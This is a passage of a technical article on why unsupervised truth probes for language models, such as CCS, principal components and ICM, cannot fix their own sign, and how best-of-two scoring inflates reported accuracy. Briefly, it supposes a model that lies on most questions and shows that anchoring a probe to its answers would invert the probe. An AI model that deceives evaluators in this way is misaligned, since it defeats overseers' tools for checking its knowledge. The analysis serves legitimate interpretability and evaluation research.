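4. Set up a linear probe, $p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, where $\tilde\phi$ is the centered activations, $\theta$ is a direction with one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
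5. Choose $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs. With $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probe's outputs on the two versions, they are
$$L_{\text{consistency}}=(p^++p^--1)^2,\qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$
6. Compute $\tilde p=\tfrac12\,(p^++1-p^-)$ as the probability that the answer is yes, and answer yes if it exceeds 0.5.

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The sum of the two losses is zero only for the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

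Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a movie review is positive. CCS was right on an average of 71.2% of the questions across five language models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. For one model, UnifiedQA, they also added an introduction full of wrong answers. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

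These accuracies assume the right orientation, which the losses do not determine. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and score each test set under whichever orientation gives the higher accuracy. They also suggest that statements joined by "and" could reveal the orientation without labels.

### Exchanging and reversing the probabilities

Suppose a probe gives the yes version of a question a probability of 0.9 and the no version 0.3. The consistency loss is $0.2^2=0.04$, the confidence loss is $0.3^2=0.09$, and the probability of yes is 0.8.

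One way to get the opposite answer is to swap the two probabilities in every pair, which changes $\tilde p$ to $1-\tilde p$. Both losses stay the same because they depend only on the sum of the two probabilities and on the smaller of the two.

Another way is to reverse the probe, replacing each $p$ with $1-p$. For a linear probe, this means changing the signs of both $\theta$ and $b$. The consistency loss again stays the same, because $p^++p^-$ remains the same distance from 1 (a sum of 1.2 becomes 0.8). But the confidence loss changes from the square of the smaller probability to the square of one minus the larger. These are equal only if the pair is perfectly consistent, with $p^++p^-=1$.

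| Operation | $p^+$, $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Probability of yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| Exchange | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| Reversal | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Exchange and reversal | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Reversal lowers the loss, which might look like evidence that the answer is no. But the last row has the same low loss and answers yes. In general, reversing a probe lowers its loss on a pair by

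$$(p^++p^--1)\,(1-|p^+-p^-|),$$

or raises it if this number is negative. An exchange changes neither the sum nor the size of the gap, so the loss difference says nothing about which version is true. The loss merely favors probes that lean toward calling both versions false over probes that lean toward calling both true. Farquhar and colleagues trace this to the confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, and see no reason to want it. Because of it, a probe that had to give every statement the same probability would do best with 0.4 instead of 0.5.

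The same four rows correspond to the four choices of sign for $\theta$ and $b$. If the centered activations of the two versions lie at 1.52 and −1.52 along $\theta$, and $b$ is 0.675, the result is the first row. Changing the sign of $\theta$ alone gives the exchange, changing both signs gives the reversal, and changing the sign of $b$ alone gives the last row. Training can therefore reach the lower loss by adjusting $b$, whichever way $\theta$ points.

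In real data, the activations for the two versions in a pair are not exact opposites, and because of the part they share, one sign of $\theta$ may have a slightly lower loss. Burns and colleagues train ten probes from random starting points and keep the one with the lowest loss, so this small difference could determine which sign they keep. But since both versions share this part, it cannot show which one is true.

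Farquhar and colleagues remove the asymmetry by using the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ in the confidence loss. All four rows then have a total loss of 0.05, and reversing a probe never changes its loss. If training starts from a random direction with $b=0$, opposite starting directions are equally likely and lead to opposite probes, so a run is equally likely to end in either orientation.

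### The sign of a principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. It subtracts the centered activations of each no version from those of the yes version, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction is the top *principal component*. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, it is the vector $w$ of length 1 that maximizes

$$w^{\top}Cw.$$

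Replacing $w$ with $-w$ reverses every answer but leaves the variance unchanged, because the two minus signs it introduces cancel. For example, if four questions have differences of 3, −2, −4 and 3 along $w$, they have differences of −3, 2, 4 and −3 along $-w$. A program may choose between the two directions by a fixed rule, such as making the entry of $w$ with the largest absolute value positive. This makes the output reproducible but does not link it to truth.

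This method was right on 70.1% of the questions in Burns and colleagues' tests, only about one percentage point less than CCS, although it has no explicit consistency loss. The research group EleutherAI suggests that it still favors a loose form of consistency. The method maximizes the variance of the difference between the yes and no scores, which equals the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. It therefore favors directions along which the yes version scores high when the no version scores low. This preference is as symmetric between yes and no as CCS's consistency loss.

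EleutherAI uses labels to choose the sign. For the principal component, it suggests picking the sign that gives the higher accuracy on the training examples. Its own method adds a preference for giving paraphrases the same score, and picks the sign by the AUC on labeled examples. This method can also use labels to find the direction, but even when it finds the direction without them, it still needs them to choose the sign.

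### Why a probe has no majority

Assuming that most classifiers beat chance can set the sign of an eigenvector that ranks them. A similar assumption doesn't work for a truth probe, because each entry in the probe's direction corresponds to an individual activation, and there is no reason to expect most activations to rise rather than fall when a statement is true.

The probe is a single labeler. Assuming that it beats chance would settle its orientation, but that assumption needs support. A person or a language-model judge who answers "yes" presumably uses the word in its ordinary sense and may have a record of correct answers. A probe newly trained from a random initialization has no such record, and its outputs have no established meaning. Until someone checks an answer or finds another way to fix the orientation, an accuracy of 85% is no more plausible than one of 15%.

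Training many probes does not determine the sign, because each probe's own sign is arbitrary. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) combine 128 or 256 probes into a weighted vote. They add the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current combination on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. This prevents the probes from canceling one another out, much as relabeling does for the draws of a mixture model. But reversing the first probe's sign would reverse the sign of the whole combination. Canavan and colleagues use labels to choose the final sign, picking the one with the higher AUC.

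If the answers are unbalanced, their prevalence can still determine the sign. Suppose true statements have an activation of 1 along some direction and false ones −1, and the answer to 80% of the questions is yes. The yes versions then average 0.6 and the no versions −0.6. After centering, the yes version minus the no version is 0.8 for questions whose answer is yes and −3.2 for the others. Anyone who knows that yes is the more common answer can label the larger group yes and the smaller group no. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so group size could not determine the sign there.

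In some applications the sign is the main finding. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, apply CCS to pairs of harmful and harmless statements in 16 models to distinguish models that internally favor the harmless statements from those that favor the harmful ones. Reversing the probe reverses this classification. If each contrast pair's probabilities add up to 1, reversal leaves both of their consistency measures unchanged, so the measures cannot be used to distinguish the two classifications.

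### Other features that satisfy the losses

Even if a few checked answers determine the sign, the probe may be detecting something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can have zero CCS loss for any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. Such a probe gives the yes version a probability of 1 and the no version 0 if the question has the property, and the opposite if it does not. They also prove that, with the symmetric loss, reversing a probe's answers on any subset of questions leaves its loss unchanged.

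The losses therefore allow a full reversal, as well as any partial reversal or substitution. Some of these probes are not linear, and training may not find all the linear ones, so in practice the result depends on which features stand out in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the language model Chinchilla and a set of movie reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Many of the CCS probes then separated the two words perfectly but were about 50% accurate on whether the reviews were positive. Both members of a contrast pair end with the same added word, so the word alone cannot distinguish them. The probes must have responded to the combination of the word and the answer.

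In another test, the prompt stated whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive. Her opinions were random, but CCS and two other unsupervised methods mostly predicted them instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, detecting whether her answer and the proposed answer are the same word would produce identical results. In either case, changing the sign would make the probes predict the opposite of Alice's opinion, which is also unrelated to the review's sentiment.

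A third test produced partial reversals. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and in the examples shown to the model, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, followed her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. Half of the texts were about companies, so a probe that was always wrong on those and always right on the rest would score 50% in either orientation, the same as guessing. Farquhar and colleagues made the pattern visible by setting the sign using only the other topics.

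### Why prominent features win

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined why CCS finds the features it does. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-7b, using nine datasets and 30 random starting points for each. CCS was almost always right on simple statements, such as which country a city is in. On COPA, which tests cause and effect, and RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another, its average accuracy was between 48% and 59%.

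Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the two CCS losses on five datasets where CCS worked well. The confidence loss alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, while the consistency loss alone gave only 60% to 70%. This is surprising because consistency was the property that motivated the method. They explain that a direction along which the activations barely vary gives every statement a probability near 0.5, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to about 1 even if the direction is unrelated to truth. The confidence loss steers the probe toward directions with high variance, which helps if truth is one of the most prominent differences between the members of a pair and does harm if something else is more prominent.

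The table shows how accurately some of the principal components of the differences classified statements, using activations at the final period of each text.

| Dataset | First component | Most accurate of the first five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 99% (first) |
| Movie reviews | 87% | 87% (first) |
| Cities and countries | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Product reviews | 53% | 92% (second) |
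| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| Sentence implication (RTE) | 58% | 66% (second) |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 49% | 65% (fifth) |

For cities and countries, flipping the sign of the first component would change its accuracy from 51% to 49%. The second component tracks truth, but an analyst without labels would not know to use it. When activations were taken at the answer word instead, the first component was 99% accurate on the same dataset, so a small change in setup can change what the first component represents.

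Schouten and Bloem also replaced CCS with an equation for finding directions along which the two members of each pair vary in opposite ways. The solutions are eigenvectors, so the result no longer depends on a random start, although its sign is still arbitrary. The eigenvalues can indicate, without labels, when CCS may be unreliable. On datasets where CCS worked reliably, one eigenvalue tended to stand out, while on the others several were of similar size, which suggests that the pairs differ in more than one feature.

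For the cause-and-effect questions, two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and concluded that the first direction represented sentiment, since it separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, but they needed the correct answers to show that it was related to truth.

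A direction can also track truth for only one kind of sentence. In statements about cities, Schouten and Bloem varied both the country and whether the sentence contained "not". One direction separated true sentences from false ones, and another separated them by whether they would be true without the "not". A probe that followed the second direction would be right on affirmative sentences and wrong on negated ones. If someone set its sign using affirmative sentences, the errors would appear only when the probe was applied to negated ones.

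### More realistic tests

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, principal components, prompting methods and several combinations on datasets closer to likely uses. They also tested probes trained on labeled answers to an easier task, which was to compare the sizes of numbers. They used the language models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

The first experiments tested features that compete with truth. The task was to choose the correct one of two solutions to school math problems. Adding a remark that a professor had arrived at one of the two answers, chosen at random, reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and an unusual verb tense by less than 2.

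A set of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact had uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the weighted votes of principal components matched the political labels better than the factual ones. On news-site comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The wording of the question is therefore weak evidence about what the two groups mean.

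Another set of tests varied the share of correct answers in the training data. If every claim is correct, every yes version is true and every no version is false, so centering removes the difference in truth along with the effect of the last word. As expected, CCS and principal components did much worse on the math problems when every training solution was correct. By the same reasoning, they should also do worse when every solution is wrong, but they did about as well as with balanced data, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

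The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but all the methods trained without labels for this task were about as confident about the opinions as about the math. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues' summary of the study, explains that some methods had learned to separate math from politics. A prompting method that repeatedly showed the model its own earlier answers classified all politically liberal opinions as correct.

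Labels from an easier task can partly solve this problem because they provide both a direction and a sign. Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, a probe trained on number comparisons distinguished safe sequences from malicious ones with an AUC of 0.87 on the larger language model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. No other method had an AUC above 0.75. Correct labels for one task can therefore determine a probe's sign without ensuring that its direction represents the right distinction in another task.

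## Orienting a probe by logic and by the meaning of words

Logic may be able to determine a probe's sign without labels. In the appendix to their paper on CCS, Burns and colleagues propose a rule based on compound statements. Suppose a probe sorts statements into groups A and B, and puts "cats are mammals" in A and "snakes are mammals" in B. If one group contains the true statements and the other the false ones, exactly one of these two statements is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. If the probe puts "cats are mammals and snakes are mammals" in B, then B is the false group. The rule doesn't require knowing which of the two original statements is true. Burns and colleagues say it should work in principle, but they did not test it.

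### Why "and" can do what "not" cannot

CCS already uses some logic, because it rewards probes that give a statement and its negation opposite labels. To see why that leaves the sign open, consider functions that take true-or-false inputs and return true or false. Such a function is *self-dual* if reversing all its inputs always reverses its output:

$$f(\neg x_1,\dots,\neg x_n)=\neg f(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

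Negation is self-dual. If $f(x)=\neg x$, then $f(\neg x)=x$, which is the negation of $f(x)$. A statement and its negation therefore still have opposite labels after the two labels are swapped.

"And" is not self-dual. "True and false" is false, and reversing both inputs gives "false and true", which is also false. Reversing the inputs and the output turns "and" into "or":

$$\neg(\neg x\wedge\neg y)=x\vee y.$$

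The table shows what a perfect probe would do with pairs of statements joined by "and", if A is really the true group.

| Groups of the two statements | Group of the joined statement | Reading with A as true | Reading with B as true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and A | A | True, true: true | False, false: false |
| A and B | B | True, false: false | False, true: true |
| B and B | B | False, false: false | True, true: true |

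The third column follows the rules for "and", and the fourth follows the rules for "or". The analyst can observe only the first two columns, which fit both sets of rules, and therefore orients the probe by the known meaning of "and". Only the middle row distinguishes the two words, because two statements from the same group produce a third from that group under either word.

Some other constructions also reveal the sign. "Exactly one of these two statements is true" is false whenever both statements come from the same group, so even those pairs would work. "At least two of these three statements are true" is self-dual, so it does not reveal the sign. The simplest case is a statement joined to its own negation, such as "cats are mammals and cats are not mammals", which is false whatever the facts are. Burns and colleagues call their rule completely unsupervised. It doesn't require asking anyone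 about the facts, but it does rely on sentences whose truth value someone knows from their form.

### Whether probes read compound statements

The rule works only if the language model evaluates the compound statement and its activations represent the result along the same direction as for simple statements. Burns and colleagues point out that CCS needs a model that actively evaluates the truth of its input, not just one that is able to.

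If every compound in a batch joins a true statement to a false one with "and", all the compounds are false, and mean-centering that batch separately removes the difference that the rule depends on. To avoid this, an analyst could include pairs from the same group in the batch or reuse the averages from the simple statements, though reusing the averages would not remove any effect of the longer wording.

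The best evidence that the direction carries over comes from probes trained with labels, which fix the sign in advance. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B using simple statements about six topics, then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". The AUC was above 0.5 in every case, so the probes kept the right orientation. They did worse on "or" for three topics: animal classes, chemical element symbols and Spanish–English translations.

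*CCS on compound sentences* reports a similar test of probes trained without labels. The test combined answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, into compound claims, for example that two given answers were both correct. Half the compound claims were correct. The table gives accuracies for CCS probes trained on single answers and for directions chosen at random.

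| Test sentences | CCS, Llama 2 70B | Random, Llama 2 70B | CCS, Llama 3 70B | Random, Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answers | 75.9% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| Two answers joined by "and" | 74.8% | 58.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Two answers joined by "or" | 63.8% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% |

Labeled probes trained on each kind of sentence were about 97% accurate, so the activations contain the information. The figures for "and" may be less encouraging than they look, because random directions scored above the 50% they should average on balanced data. This suggests that the test used whichever orientation scored better for each set of sentences. If so, a CCS probe could have had the wrong orientation on "and" statements and still scored 75%. The test also did not separate compounds with one wrong answer, which the rule depends on, from those with two.

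*CCS on compound sentences* attributes the poor results for "or" to its ambiguity, since it can mean "one or both" or "only one". That ambiguity would not affect the rule, because both readings are true when exactly one statement in the pair is true.

The same post suggests building conjunctions into the training loss, with a penalty of

$$\big[p(x_1\text{ and }x_2)-p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\big]^2.$$

Unlike the CCS losses, this penalty depends on the probe's orientation. If a probe assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 to two statements and 0.2 to their conjunction, the penalty is 0.0004. Reversing the probe changes these probabilities to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, and raises the penalty to 0.52.

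At least one paper has tried this rule. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used conjunctive logic to make CCS "fully unsupervised". Its abstract gives no success rate for choosing the sign, so it is weak evidence about how reliable the step is.

Interpreting "and" perfectly would not guarantee that the probe detects truth. A widely held set of mistaken beliefs also fits the rule, since people who reject one of two claims will reject the claim that both hold. Features unrelated to truth can fit it by accident. A two-clause sentence mentions an animal if either clause does, so the rule would assign a sign to a probe that detects animals as if it detected falsehood.

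### Pooling many pairs

A single pair may indicate the wrong sign, so an analyst would naturally use the majority result from many pairs. Suppose each pair indicates the right sign with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Chance that one pair is right | 11 pairs | 101 pairs | 1,001 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
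| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

If each of 101 pairs has a 60% chance of indicating the correct sign, a majority vote picks the wrong sign about 2% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding pairs makes that error more likely. The method therefore assumes that pairs of statements are right more often than chance, the same assumption made earlier about labelers.

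The rate could easily fall below 50%. Suppose a probe's output for a compound is roughly the average of its outputs for the two parts, plus a small constant due to the longer sentence. For one true and one false statement, the average is near the boundary, so the constant determines which side the compound falls on. If the constant pushes compounds toward the true group, nearly every pair will indicate the wrong sign. The pairs also would not be independent, because the same constant affects them all.

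Comparing "and" with "or" for the same two statements would remove such a constant. The two words may also affect the activations in ways unrelated to truth, but we can measure this effect with same-group pairs, for which "and" and "or" give the same truth value. Suppose a probe's average output for mixed pairs is 0.62 with "and" and 0.70 with "or", while for same-group pairs it is 0.65 and 0.66. Changing "and" to "or" raises the output by 0.08 for mixed pairs and only 0.01 for same-group pairs, which suggests that high outputs mean true. Under the original rule, high outputs would mean false, because the mixed "and" statements score above 0.5.

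This comparison still assumes that the language model does not confuse "and" with "or". If the model swapped their meanings, a reversed probe would produce the same numbers. This assumption is much safer than the one it replaces, since a capable model has seen both words used correctly many times.

### The model's own answers

A simpler anchor is to ask the language model the same questions and pick the sign that makes the probe agree with most of its answers. This treats the model as the trusted labeler, like the moderator in the spam example, and it would often work. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy was 67.2% for the models' own answers and 71.2% for CCS. If the errors were independent, the two would agree on 57% of questions, and a test set of 400 would give the right sign more than 99% of the time. For GPT-J, a weaker model, the accuracies were 56.0% and 61.7%. Under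 the same assumption, the two would agree on 51.4% of questions, and 400 questions would give the right sign only about 71% of the time.

More questions would help GPT-J but not a model that usually answers falsely. If a model lies on 60% of the questions and a probe follows the model's internal knowledge perfectly, the probe disagrees with most of the model's answers. This anchor would then reverse the probe, so that it labels the lies as true. The misleading introduction in the UnifiedQA test would not have caused this, because most of the model's answers were still right. The model may not have been imitating falsehoods in that test anyway, since Burns and colleagues saw similar effects when the answers in the introduction were correct.

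Agreement with a model's outputs also cannot show which direction of a probe is positive when those outputs are uninformative. Burns and colleagues ran CCS on a version of the DeBERTa model in a setup where they did not expect its outputs to be useful, and CCS classified 93.7% of product reviews correctly.

### Letting the words "True" and "False" choose

Some newer methods don't use a probe and make the language model assign the words "True" and "False" directly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. Each example ends with "I think this Claim is", followed by one of the two words. The score of a set of labels is

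$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labeled examples})-I,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to label $y_i$ for claim $x_i$, $I$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ is a weight, initially 50. The search works as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds more probable after reading the examples labeled so far.
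3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if the score rises. If it falls, accept it only sometimes, and less often for larger drops and later in the search.
5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes revisiting examples that already have labels.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The other two compare hacking a program's tests with writing correct code. Labeling the claims false, true, false, true is consistent, and so is true, false, true, false. If the labels were two invented words, the model could learn either pattern from the examples. But the model was trained on a lot of text that uses "true" in its ordinary sense, so it assigns the first pattern a higher probability.

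Even a small preference for each label can matter, because the score adds up over all the examples. If the average label had a probability of 0.90 under the right labeling and 0.85 under its reverse, the likelihoods for 256 examples would differ by a factor of about two million. The search could still get stuck in the reversed labeling, because it changes only a few labels at a time. Wen and colleagues tested this by making all the initial labels wrong. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately, whereas a full reversal would have lowered it to far below 50%.

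The logical rules sometimes help choose the orientation too. For math problems, ICM requires that two different answers to the same question not both be true. Reversing the labels breaks this rule whenever a question has two different wrong answers. For comparisons, the rule is that "A is better" contradicts "B is better". This rule still holds after a reversal, so only the words can orient the labels. They seem to have done so on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, where ICM's labels led to an accuracy of 68.0%. CCS reached only 53.0%, even though Wen and colleagues scored it under its better orientation.

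Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. The lower figure is close to chance, whereas reversing the 75%-accurate labels would have given 25%. Neither group reports a fully inverted labeling.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found direct evidence that the words carry much of the information. They showed models a few examples labeled at random, half "True" and half "False", so the labels couldn't indicate an orientation. These examples alone closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labeled ones. They probably made the task and the answer format clear, and the models had already learned which word to use.

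ICM's 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA calls for more caution because, as Shrivastava and colleagues explain, its consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question belonged together. This makes grouping the answers much easier, though it does not reveal which group is true. It can also indirectly favor the right orientation. For example, the wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government included London, Rome and Moscow. Calling them all true is an obvious contradiction, so a model may find "all false" more probable without knowing the right city.

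*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods of this kind as unsupervised on their own but semi-supervised as part of the whole training process. This description fits the anchor, since the meaning of "True" comes from text that people wrote. The method inherits the faults of that text, and Shrivastava and colleagues warn that it may fail where prominent and consistent human beliefs are wrong. It also relies on the model's outputs, so it does little to guard against a model that has learned to misuse the word "True" when asked about certain subjects.

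### Borrowing the sign from easier questions

With labeled answers to easy questions, an analyst can orient a probe without relying on the model's outputs or its reading of "and". The analyst could train the probe on the hard questions without labels, test it on the easy ones, and reverse it if it gets most of them wrong. Canavan and colleagues make fuller use of the easy labels. One of their methods trains a probe on two losses at once, the CCS loss for the hard questions and a supervised loss for comparisons of numbers. Another weights many probes according to their AUC on the number comparisons, giving a probe with an AUC of 0.6 about seven times the weight of one with 0.4.

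Whether the sign carries over depends on the language model and the kind of sentence. Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on trivia questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered. The model's sampled answers were 55% correct overall, but those that a probe classified as true were 64% correct. Probes trained on affirmative statements carried over less reliably to negated ones. For Llama-2-7B, their AUCs were no better than chance on any of the six topics, but they succeeded on four topics for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. An analyst who uses easy questions to set the sign should therefore include negated statements among them, especially with a weaker model.

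## Measuring accuracy when the orientation is unknown

Researchers usually test unsupervised methods on questions whose answers they already know. They can then let the answer key choose the orientation, by calculating the accuracy both ways and reporting the larger figure. If $A$ is the accuracy under one orientation, the reported score is

$$\max(A,\;1-A).$$

A probe that is right on 10% of the questions gets a score of 90%.

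This best-of-two scoring measures how well a method separates true statements from false ones, not how often it would be right for someone without an answer key. If the method's orientation is random, that person can expect 50% accuracy, however well the method separates the statements.

Burns and colleagues score CCS this way, choosing the better orientation separately for each test set. They compare CCS with the models' own answers, which don't require this choice because the answer words already have meanings.

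Canavan and colleagues choose the direction with the higher AUC (also called AUROC). For a truth probe, AUC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so reversing the probe turns an AUC of 0.75 into 0.25.

Canavan and colleagues apply this rule to probes trained entirely without labels. Their probe trained on number comparisons takes its sign from the labels for those comparisons, so a wrong sign would lower its score. With the larger language model, it still beat every other method at detecting malicious commands when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. Its advantage over the unsupervised probes in that test is therefore probably larger than the gap in reported scores.

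### Random guessing no longer scores 50%

Best-of-two scoring raises the score of a method that knows nothing. If a probe guesses at random on $n$ balanced items, its accuracy averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt n$. The reported score is 0.5 plus the distance between the accuracy and 0.5, and for a normal distribution that distance averages about 0.8 standard deviations. The expected score is therefore about

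$$0.5+\frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}.$$

The same reasoning gives about $0.5+0.46/\sqrt n$ for the AUC.

| Test items | Average accuracy reported for random guessing | Accuracy that about 5% of random guessers exceed | Average AUC reported for random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 58.0% | 70% | 0.59 |
| 200 | 52.8% | 57% | 0.53 |
| 400 | 52.0% | 55% | 0.52 |

Burns and colleagues used 400 test items for most datasets and 200 for COPA, so this effect could explain only two or three percentage points of a score. It matters more when someone divides a test set by topic into small groups and chooses an orientation for each.

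The formula assumes independent guesses, but a random direction in a model's activations responds to features that many items share. It may therefore be right on 40% or 60% of the items however large the test set is, and best-of-two scoring gives 60% in either case. In the test of CCS on compound sentences, random directions averaged 60.2% on single answers for Llama 2 70B. Independent guessing would produce that average only with about 15 test items, far fewer than TruthfulQA's 817 questions would supply. A better baseline is a set of random directions scored under the same rule, which Canavan and colleagues include.

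Other choices made with the answer key also raise the baseline. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for the direction that best separates true sentences from false ones in small language models, and reported the layer with the highest AUC. To measure the effect of choosing the layer, Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within each of 45 sentence pairs and repeated the whole procedure, including the search over layers. Over 200 repetitions, these meaningless labels gave an average AUC of 0.588. The excess over 0.5 came from choosing the layer, since Vicidomini had set the sign using separate training data. The real labels gave 0.938, so the choice of layer doesn't explain most of the result.

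### One orientation or one per dataset

A researcher with several datasets can choose one orientation for all of them or choose separately for each. The table compares the two choices for a probe tested on two datasets of equal size.

| Accuracy on the two datasets | Orientation fixed in advance | One choice for both | A choice for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
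| 10% and 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

In the second row, checking one answer would probably be enough to correct the probe on every dataset. In the last row, any single orientation is wrong for one of the datasets, and choosing the orientation separately for each dataset hides this.

Vicidomini found a real case like the one in the last row. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. Choosing the sign separately for each kind of sentence would raise the second AUC to 0.921 and give an average of 0.951. With one sign for both kinds, the average is 0.530. This lower average is more useful to someone applying the probe to ordinary text, which contains both kinds. A direction fitted to both kinds together reached 0.954 on negated sentences without a change of sign.

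The choice of rule also affects what a transfer test can show. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others. Probes trained on product reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8%, slightly higher than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues conclude that models may represent truth in a way that doesn't depend on the task. If they chose the orientation again for each test set, as their description of the scoring suggests, the result shows that one direction separates right from wrong answers on many tasks, but not that the same end of that direction means "right" on all of them.

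### Matching many classes

With more than two classes, the counterpart of best-of-two scoring is to try every one-to-one matching of groups to classes and report the highest accuracy. *ProtoGCD* (2025) writes this as

$$\text{ACC}=\max_{p}\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\{y_i=p(\tilde y_i)\},$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the group that the model gives item $i$, $y_i$ is its true class, $M$ is the number of items and $p$ ranges over all the matchings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, by solving the same assignment problem as the relabeling methods for mixture models.

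This search raises the expected score of random guessing more than a choice between two orientations does. For three equally common classes, that score is about $1/3+0.64/\sqrt n$, or 46% with 25 items and 36.5% with 400. The search can also overstate the accuracy of labelers who use the class names in their ordinary sense. For the labelers who confused dogs with wolves, it would swap the two names and give an accuracy of 70%, although they labeled only 56.7% of the pictures correctly.

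*Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task of the same name, which has a similar problem. A model receives some labeled images from known categories and must sort unlabeled images that may belong to those categories or to new ones. Vaze and colleagues scored the model's clusters by the best matching. In many later models, the labeled images determine which output represents each known category, so only the outputs for new categories still need names.

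Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* that researchers still matched all the outputs, which can cause errors to be counted as correct answers. In their example, a known category's output and a new category's output are right on 7 and 5 images under their proper names. Swapping the names makes 46 and 44 other images count as correct, which raises the total from 12 to 90.

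Wang and colleagues propose keeping the names of the known categories and matching only the new ones. An image from a new category that the model assigns to a known one then always counts as an error. On Herbarium 19, a collection of plant images with 683 categories, this scoring change reduced one model's accuracy on new categories from 38.26% to 12.63% and moved it from second place to last among seven models. On CIFAR-10, which has ten easily distinguished categories, the change made no difference to any of the seven models.

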